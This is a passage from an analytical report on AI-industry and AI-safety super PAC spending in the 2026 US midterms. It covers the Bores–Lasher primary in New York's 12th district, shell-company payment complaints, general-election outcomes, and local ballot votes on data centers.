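They have good reason to avoid the subject. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules, commissioned the poll, so the true share may be lower. A candidate who wins this way pleases the donor but gets no mandate from voters on AI policy.

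Other spending supported incumbents who were likely to win anyway. According to Transformer's tracker, Think Big spent about $504,000 backing Joseph Morelle, a Democratic congressman from upstate New York, who won his primary. A few allies can be enough for a group that wants to block a bill, and Matt Sledge said in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the aim may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress".

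Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats in April, urging them to reject Leading the Future's support. Candidates can't stop a super PAC's advertisements, so the letter could at most make the support embarrassing.

### What the win rates mean

By 9 July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. The group had therefore won 96 percent of the decided races. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won, a rate of 91 percent.

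Other endorsers did about as well without AI money. Candidates endorsed by Trump won 96 percent of their 2026 primaries (Conroy and Yang, 2026, *Trump's endorsees won 96% of their primaries in 2026*). Center-left groups' candidates won 90 percent of their Democratic House primaries (Holtz, 2026, *The Center-Left Outperformed Progressives in House Primaries*). Leading the Future won 25 of its 26 decided races, compared with the roughly 24 expected if half had Trump's win rate and half had the center-left rate.

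In the spring, Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three candidates in reliably Republican districts, and Trump had already endorsed two of them, Fox News reported. All three faced primary challengers, so the money could still have affected who won.

The networks spent more of their money on competitive races than their win rates suggest. Sledge found that most of the $50.7 million went to primaries where the outcome was in doubt, but the Bores race alone accounts for 42 percent of that total. Sledge's finding would hold even if only about $4 million of the remaining $29.4 million, or 14 percent, went to races in doubt, though the true share could be much higher.

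Public First won ten of 11 races but spent most of its money on the one it lost. It spent roughly $13 million on Bores, about two-thirds of its total spending through the end of June.

### New York's 12th district

The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is safely Democratic. Its longtime congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Bores, a 35-year-old assemblyman who had worked for the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. His main opponents were Lasher, another assemblyman; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; and the lawyer George Conway.

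Leading the Future attacked Bores early. One of its first ads said laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Other ads attacked his work for Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among the network's donors. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider supporting Alex Bores* argued that the network avoided mentioning AI safety because its position was unpopular. The first ads did not avoid the subject, but the position's unpopularity may explain why the message changed.

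Bores's supporters eventually spent far more than his attackers. By early March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against him and AI safety groups had spent about $600,000 for him. By 4 June the totals were $4.17 million against and $5.50 million for, according to Transformer's tracker. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that the final totals were about $8 million against and $19 million for. About $13.5 million of the support therefore came in the last three weeks. The two sides' $27 million total was about $250 for every vote cast.

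WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, puts spending by all AI and technology groups at more than $29 million. That total is higher than Sledge's $21.3 million because it includes groups outside the two networks, such as You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto investor Chris Larsen that spent $3.3 million supporting Bores.

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. By early June, Anthropic employees had given $186,000, Google employees $73,800 and OpenAI employees $57,500. OpenAI's president, meanwhile, was funding efforts to defeat Bores.

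Polls gave very different pictures of the race, partly because the two networks commissioned some of them.

| Poll in 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February, Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| 22–25 February, Schoen Cooperman for Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| 26–27 February, Public Policy Polling for Public First | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
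| 9–13 March, Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| 16–22 April, Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| 16–17 May, Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| **Result, 23 June** | **34.9%** | **38.9%** | **10.9%** | |

Each network shared its own February poll with Transformer, which compared the two polls in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Leading the Future's poll had Bores in third place, and Public First's had him narrowly ahead.

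Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes out of about 108,000. On election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. No AI group spent heavily for or against him.

### Did the attack defeat Bores?

Leading the Future's $8 million attack could have been enough on its own to defeat Bores. It would account for his whole margin of defeat if it lost him one vote for every $1,860 spent. The study of television advertising found that campaigns paid only about $125 to $365 for each extra vote in the general elections it priced. Each additional dollar has less effect when a single district sees so many ads, but the effect would have to shrink a lot for the attack not to have changed the result.

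The AI money as a whole probably helped Bores. His supporters spent $19 million and his attackers spent $8 million, so unless attacks work much better than positive ads, he would have done worse if neither side had spent anything. He might have won if he had received the same support without the attacks. But much of that support was a response to the attacks, so he would probably have received much less without them.

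Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores himself thought the spending had made AI a more prominent issue, as he told The Intercept. The candidates discussed AI regulation in their debate, as Izaguirre (2026) reports in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*.

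The attacks very likely made Bores better known, but the polls don't show how many votes that gained him. Two polls taken in the same week of February put him at 11 percent and 20 percent. The higher figure, from Public First, matches Emerson's in May, so whether he gained support between February and May depends on which February poll was right. He gained 15 points after May's poll, but Lasher gained 17. Most of the pro-Bores money also arrived in those last weeks, which makes it hard to separate a backlash against the attacks from the effect of ordinary advertising.

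Local factors explain Lasher's strength better than AI money does. He had worked for former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who contributed $10 million to support him, and much of Manhattan's Democratic establishment had endorsed him. He was already the clear favorite in prediction markets in March. He won the Upper West Side comfortably and did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, while Bores did best in younger neighborhoods. Only 12 percent of Bores's campaign money came from donors in the district, according to City & State (2026).

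AI also ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters in a Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Lasher and Bores agreed on much of AI policy, so a voter who cared about it had little reason to prefer one over the other.

Lasher's local support probably made him the favorite, and the fight over AI probably helped turn Bores from one of several challengers into Lasher's closest rival.

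### Whether other politicians will be afraid

Defeating Bores did little for Leading the Future's policy aims, since the winner supported the same state law. The attack makes more sense as a warning that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input can expect to be attacked. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians".

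There is little sign so far that the warning worked. On the same day, Utah Republicans nominated Doug Fiefia for the state senate after he had campaigned openly against AI super PAC money. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate Bores's defeat, which Calvin took as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible. The money it raised against Bores also made him nationally famous while he was an assemblyman, which an ambitious legislator might welcome.

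But the warning could still lead fewer legislators to draft strong bills, an effect that voting records would not show. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was not attacked, while Bores led the campaign for it and became a target. A cautious legislator could conclude that legislators can safely vote for AI rules but risk being targeted if they write them.

The next target may also get less help. Public First could spend about $13 million on Bores because it made him its main cause, but it can't do that for dozens of candidates. Kovacevich doubted that the two sides would fight another battle like this one. A legislator who expects $8 million in attacks and only $1 million in support has more to fear than Bores's result suggests.

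### Payments through new Delaware companies

Leading the Future's filings name its donors but reveal little about who received its money. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group since December 2025, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered services including ad production, airtime purchases and consulting.

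The Campaign Legal Center had filed a complaint about the two companies with the Federal Election Commission on 5 May, according to its summary, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). By then, Think Big had reported that 96.8 percent of its spending went to Lantern, and American Mission had reported that 94.4 percent of its spending went to Summit Ridge. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on ads. Both gave mail centers as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

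A super PAC may hire a contractor that uses subcontractors, but the Campaign Legal Center argues in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that federal law forbids using a shell company to hide the businesses that do the work. It thinks Summit Ridge and Lantern are shells because new companies with no public presence could hardly provide so many services themselves. If so, the super PACs should have disclosed the real suppliers and what each one did.

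The complaint suggests that some political consultants may not want their clients to know they work for a network that supports both parties, since consultants usually work for only one. Others, it suggests, may not want the public to connect them with opposition to AI rules. Whatever the motive, hiding suppliers makes it harder to check whether a super PAC and a candidate use the same consultants, which can be a sign of illegal coordination.

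Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal, and nobody has ruled on the complaint. The commission did not have enough members to act on it in late October, so people voted without a ruling.

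## AI money in the November 2026 general election

AI super PACs spent far less on the general election than on the primaries. In the competitive races they entered, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than which network had paid for the advertisements. The results on data centers were clearer, with voters opposing them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

### How much the groups spent

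*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), citing Transformer's tracker, reports that AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 federal elections, including primaries, by 6 November. Groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million of this, about 60 percent more than the $27.9 million from the industry's side. Fundraising announcements would have led people to expect the industry's side to spend more, since Leading the Future alone had announced more than $125 million.

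Another tracker, run by Molly White, gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. The totals differ partly because the trackers count different groups as AI groups. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a "curated set" of committees with known ties to the industry. In South Carolina's Senate race, Transformer's data show $3.2 million in support for the Republican, Darline Graham. White's tracker shows $4.8 million, which includes money from Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers. This $1.6 million difference is about a quarter of the gap between the two totals.

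White also gives a much larger figure, $250 million, but $170 million of that was crypto money. None of these totals covers state elections, where Meta concentrated its spending, or nonprofits' ads that discuss AI without supporting or opposing a candidate. The November figures may change slightly, because committees had until 3 December to file their full post-election reports.

Leading the Future had $31 million available in July, and Axios wrote that the biggest spending might still be ahead. By 26 October the network had put only $7.4 million into general-election races and still held $34 million. In the end it spent about $10 million on the general election and had just over $20 million left.

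Observers who spoke to Sledge thought public anger had scared the AI groups away from contested races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". He may be right, but ordinary electoral strategy could also explain the groups' choices. A group that mainly wants access to future lawmakers has good reason to prefer safe seats, and a bad year for Republicans was a poor time to spend heavily on Republican candidates.

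### Who won the competitive races

The table lists the main contests for which dollar amounts or vote shares are known, based on *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The vote shares are from the morning after the election, so the final counts may differ slightly.

| Race | Candidate | Network | Spent in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
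| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Leading the Future | – | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
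| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Stan reports that most of Leading the Future's $10 million went to safe seats, which is hard to reconcile with $4.8 million for Graham alone. But the sums in the table cover the whole election cycle, so some of the money probably paid for primary advertising. Some of Graham's support also came from Building the Future, which Gage counts as part of the network, though others may not.

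Four other Democrats whom Public First supported won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, so his victory sends one of the best-known authors of state AI legislation to Congress. Three more Republicans whom Public First supported lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, and Rhett Marques in Alabama.

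Leading the Future's network backed Moskowitz, who won a competitive general-election race in Florida's 25th district. He won by about 5 points, a closer result than Flint's defeat in Montana, and Public First thought the seat winnable enough to spend $857,000 on his opponent. The race contradicts Hashim's claim that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future played in. It also contradicts Gage's claim that the group lost every competitive general-election race it entered, although Gage lists Moskowitz among the network's wins.

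Leading the Future's candidates therefore won one of four competitive races. The win improves its record only slightly, because Moskowitz received less than 5 percent of what the network spent on its candidates in those races.

A separate group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republicans who favored the AI industry. It spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, and all three lost their Senate races.

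### The Democratic wave

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. With a national swing that large, most Republicans in close races would have lost with or without AI money. Sorting the two networks' 13 candidates by party shows how much the swing mattered.

| | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
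| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Party predicted the results better than network did. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right 12 times out of 13, compared with eight for guessing that candidates backed by Public First would win and those backed by Leading the Future would lose. Leaving out Wiener's seat, which was safe for Democrats, hardly changes the comparison.

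Ricketts was the exception, and Public First can't take much credit for his result. Crypto groups spent about $13.5 million against his opponent, nearly fifty times what Public First spent supporting him.

Rich donors with no particular interest in AI rules also did badly that night. Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races, according to *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026). In White's early count of combined crypto and AI spending, the side the industries backed lost nine of twelve competitive races. Most of the money behind those losing campaigns was crypto money spent in Ohio, so the count is weak evidence about AI money.

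Graham's loss does not prove that the advertisements failed, either. The research on television found that an extra vote in a Senate race costs roughly $200, so $4.8 million would buy about 24,000 votes in South Carolina. If turnout was about 1.7 million, as in the state's 2022 election for governor, Graham lost by around 75,000. The advertisements could have worked as well as advertisements normally do without changing the result. Even if all 24,000 voters had switched from her opponent, Annie Andrews, the margin would have shrunk by only 48,000.

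### What a fair comparison would need

The natural test is to compare the candidates AI groups supported with similar candidates they didn't. Allies of Turning Point USA, a conservative group that also spent heavily and lost, made a rough version of this comparison. According to Political Wire's *Turning Point USA Bet On the Midterms and Lost* (2026), they said many Republicans without the group's support lost by similar margins. If true, this suggests that the group's support neither hurt nor helped its candidates.

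A careful study of AI money would start with every race that forecasters rated competitive in, say, early September, before most of the general-election money arrived. It would predict each Republican's vote from the district's past results and the national swing, then check whether Republicans backed by AI money beat their predictions more often than the others did. It would also have to control for incumbency and all other spending.

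This won't work well with so few races. Suppose candidates typically finish 5 points above or below such a prediction for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a scandal or a popular opponent. Leading the Future supported only two Republicans in the competitive House races above, so their average would typically be off by about 3.5 points through chance alone. A few hundred thousand dollars of advertising would probably have a smaller effect than that. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take roughly 200 candidates backed by AI money and 200 without it.

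Even data on 400 candidates wouldn't show whether the spending affected results if the groups chose whom to help using information the researchers lacked. A super PAC with private polls would look ineffective if it used them to find and help struggling allies, and powerful if it used them to avoid those candidates.

Florida's 25th district avoids part of this problem, because both networks spent on the same race. Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate lost to Moskowitz. But Moskowitz was a Democratic incumbent in a very good year for Democrats, so he might have won by about the same margin if neither network had spent anything.

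### Two groups that targeted the industry's allies

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together wanted to punish politicians close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from people who work in AI and from two unions that represent teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy.

All five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost, and so did all six of Tomorrow Together's. Gage reports this as 11 for 11, but both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so they had ten different targets between them. The other nine included Flint and Buckhout, whom Leading the Future supported.

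Nine of the ten were Republicans. If each had a 90 percent chance of losing without the groups' advertisements, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39 percent of the time. The true odds were probably higher, because a national swing affects every candidate at once. As with Fairshake's win rate, the result may reflect which candidates the groups chose, except that these groups may have picked likely losers to oppose instead of likely winners to support.

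The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. His defeat is the more interesting case because a wave against Republicans can't explain it, though an anti-incumbent mood or a strong challenger might.

### Whether AI decided votes

Gage writes that AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" for 56 percent of the voters in an NBC exit poll. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, cites the same percentage from Time magazine, but as the share for whom "AI centers" were a major factor in voting for Congress. The wording matters because someone who objects to a nearby data center may have no opinion about AI models. Gage's version also combines two answers of different strength.

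Polls from October make AI look far less important. When the New York Times and Siena asked voters for the most important issue in deciding their vote, less than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, which tied for 19th place. The economy came first with 22 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent chose AI as the country's most important problem. AI still ranked above education in the Reuters poll, and above crime and gun policy in the Times' survey of battleground states, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which collected these polls.

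Those results are compatible with the exit poll because a voter can call the economy, health care and data centers all major factors but name only one as the most important. Many of the 56 percent were probably loyal Democrats or Republicans who would have voted the same way if nobody had mentioned AI. To decide an election, an issue has to change whom people vote for or whether they vote, and neither kind of poll measures that.

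Campaign messaging is better evidence that AI mattered somewhat, because campaigns test their messages and pay to broadcast them. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. The Democrats' House campaign committee suggested messages about AI and data centers to outside groups in almost half of the key battleground races. These messages often accused Republicans of supporting $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. On the Republican side, a super PAC with Trump's support attacked Democrats over their links to data centers.

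The morning after the election, Hashim concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* and Chow's (2026) *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* both attribute the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

Worries about AI overlapped with worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption, which already favored Democrats. AI may well have added to the party's lead, but with a margin this large, Democrats would probably have won most of the same seats without it. Public First's co-leader, Brad Carson, argued before the election that a small number of intense voters could decide very close races. That could have happened in a few races, but nobody has shown which ones.

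### The votes on data centers

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, nearly 20 of them in Ohio. The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a data center ban to the city's charter. In Perry, Ohio, they put financial and operating limits on large data center companies that seek tax breaks, according to a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*.

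These votes are the strongest evidence of public opinion from that day, because ballot measures have no party label and the national wave can't easily explain the results. But they aren't a representative sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people already object to a data center. People also object for local reasons, such as noise or higher electricity bills, so their votes don't show what they think about safety tests for AI models or federal preemption.

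The measures may affect the AI industry more than any race its super PACs entered. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned new US data center capacity. That estimate also takes into account the Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to restrict data centers. Mathis quotes Politico's view that the results were unlikely to stop construction but could make it more expensive. Companies could also build in states with fewer restrictions.

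### How support can become a liability

Political spending can backfire when the opponent campaigns against the money. Because Leading the Future's advertisements rarely mention AI, many voters learn who paid for them only if the opponent says so. The candidate they help can't return the money.

In South Carolina, Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". In her victory speech, Andrews promised that local people would make decisions about their communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies" (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown said in his own speech, "I do not work for data centers." Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress and governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to Semafor.

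The attack on the money can cancel out the advertising without persuading many people. If the super PACs' $4.8 million gained Graham 24,000 votes, the attack would erase that gain by driving away one voter in 70. If the advertisements were half as effective, one in 140 would be enough. An opponent can also repeat a good nickname for free at every rally and in every interview, while the super PACs have to pay each time they run an advertisement.

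The money plausibly hurt Graham, because South Carolina rarely elects a Democrat to the Senate and voters elsewhere were rejecting data centers on the same day. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Republicans also lost Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, so the wave could explain Graham's defeat without any backlash. Andrews might also have connected Graham with data centers even if the super PACs had spent nothing.

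Moskowitz is a counterexample. He won with Leading the Future's support, so a Democrat could accept the AI industry's help that year and still win. It may matter more whether the opponent makes an issue of the money, and Singer was badly placed to do so because Public First was spending more on him.

The best direct evidence is still Guardrails Alliance's own poll, in which most voters said AI super PAC support would put them off a candidate. But people are poor at predicting how one fact will affect their vote, so an experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could show the same advertisement to two random groups of voters, tell only one group who paid for it, show a third group no advertisement, and ask all three how they plan to vote. If the informed group were less likely to vote for the candidate than the group that saw no advertisement, the support would have done more harm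 than good.

### What the networks say, and 2028

Leading the Future told Politico that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It has $20 million left, about twice what it spent on this general election, and its main donors could easily give more. Before the vote, industry groups had argued that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. The results are consistent with much of that, though they don't explain why Leading the Future's own candidates did so badly.

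Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." The new Congress is more likely to regulate AI, but Public First's spending had little to do with that. The Democrats it backed won in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere, and its attempt to elect Republicans who favor AI safeguards mostly failed. That failure is a problem for a group that wants both parties to support safety rules, particularly because Trump can still veto a bill that only Democrats want.

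Some Republicans are changing their position without Public First's help. On 11 November Senator Josh Hawley backed a nationwide moratorium on data centers. Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that the party should write the White House accord into law to win the issue by 2028. Fear of losing on AI may persuade more Republicans than a few hundred thousand dollars in campaign support did.

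Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic". If it succeeds by 2028, it could also hurt candidates who want stricter rules. Public First's donors include AI executives and employees, so an opponent could attack its funding as "AI money" as easily as Leading the Future's. Guardrails Alliance itself takes donations from people who work in the industry. To tell these groups apart, voters would need to know what each one wants as well as who funds it, and super PAC advertisements seldom include either.
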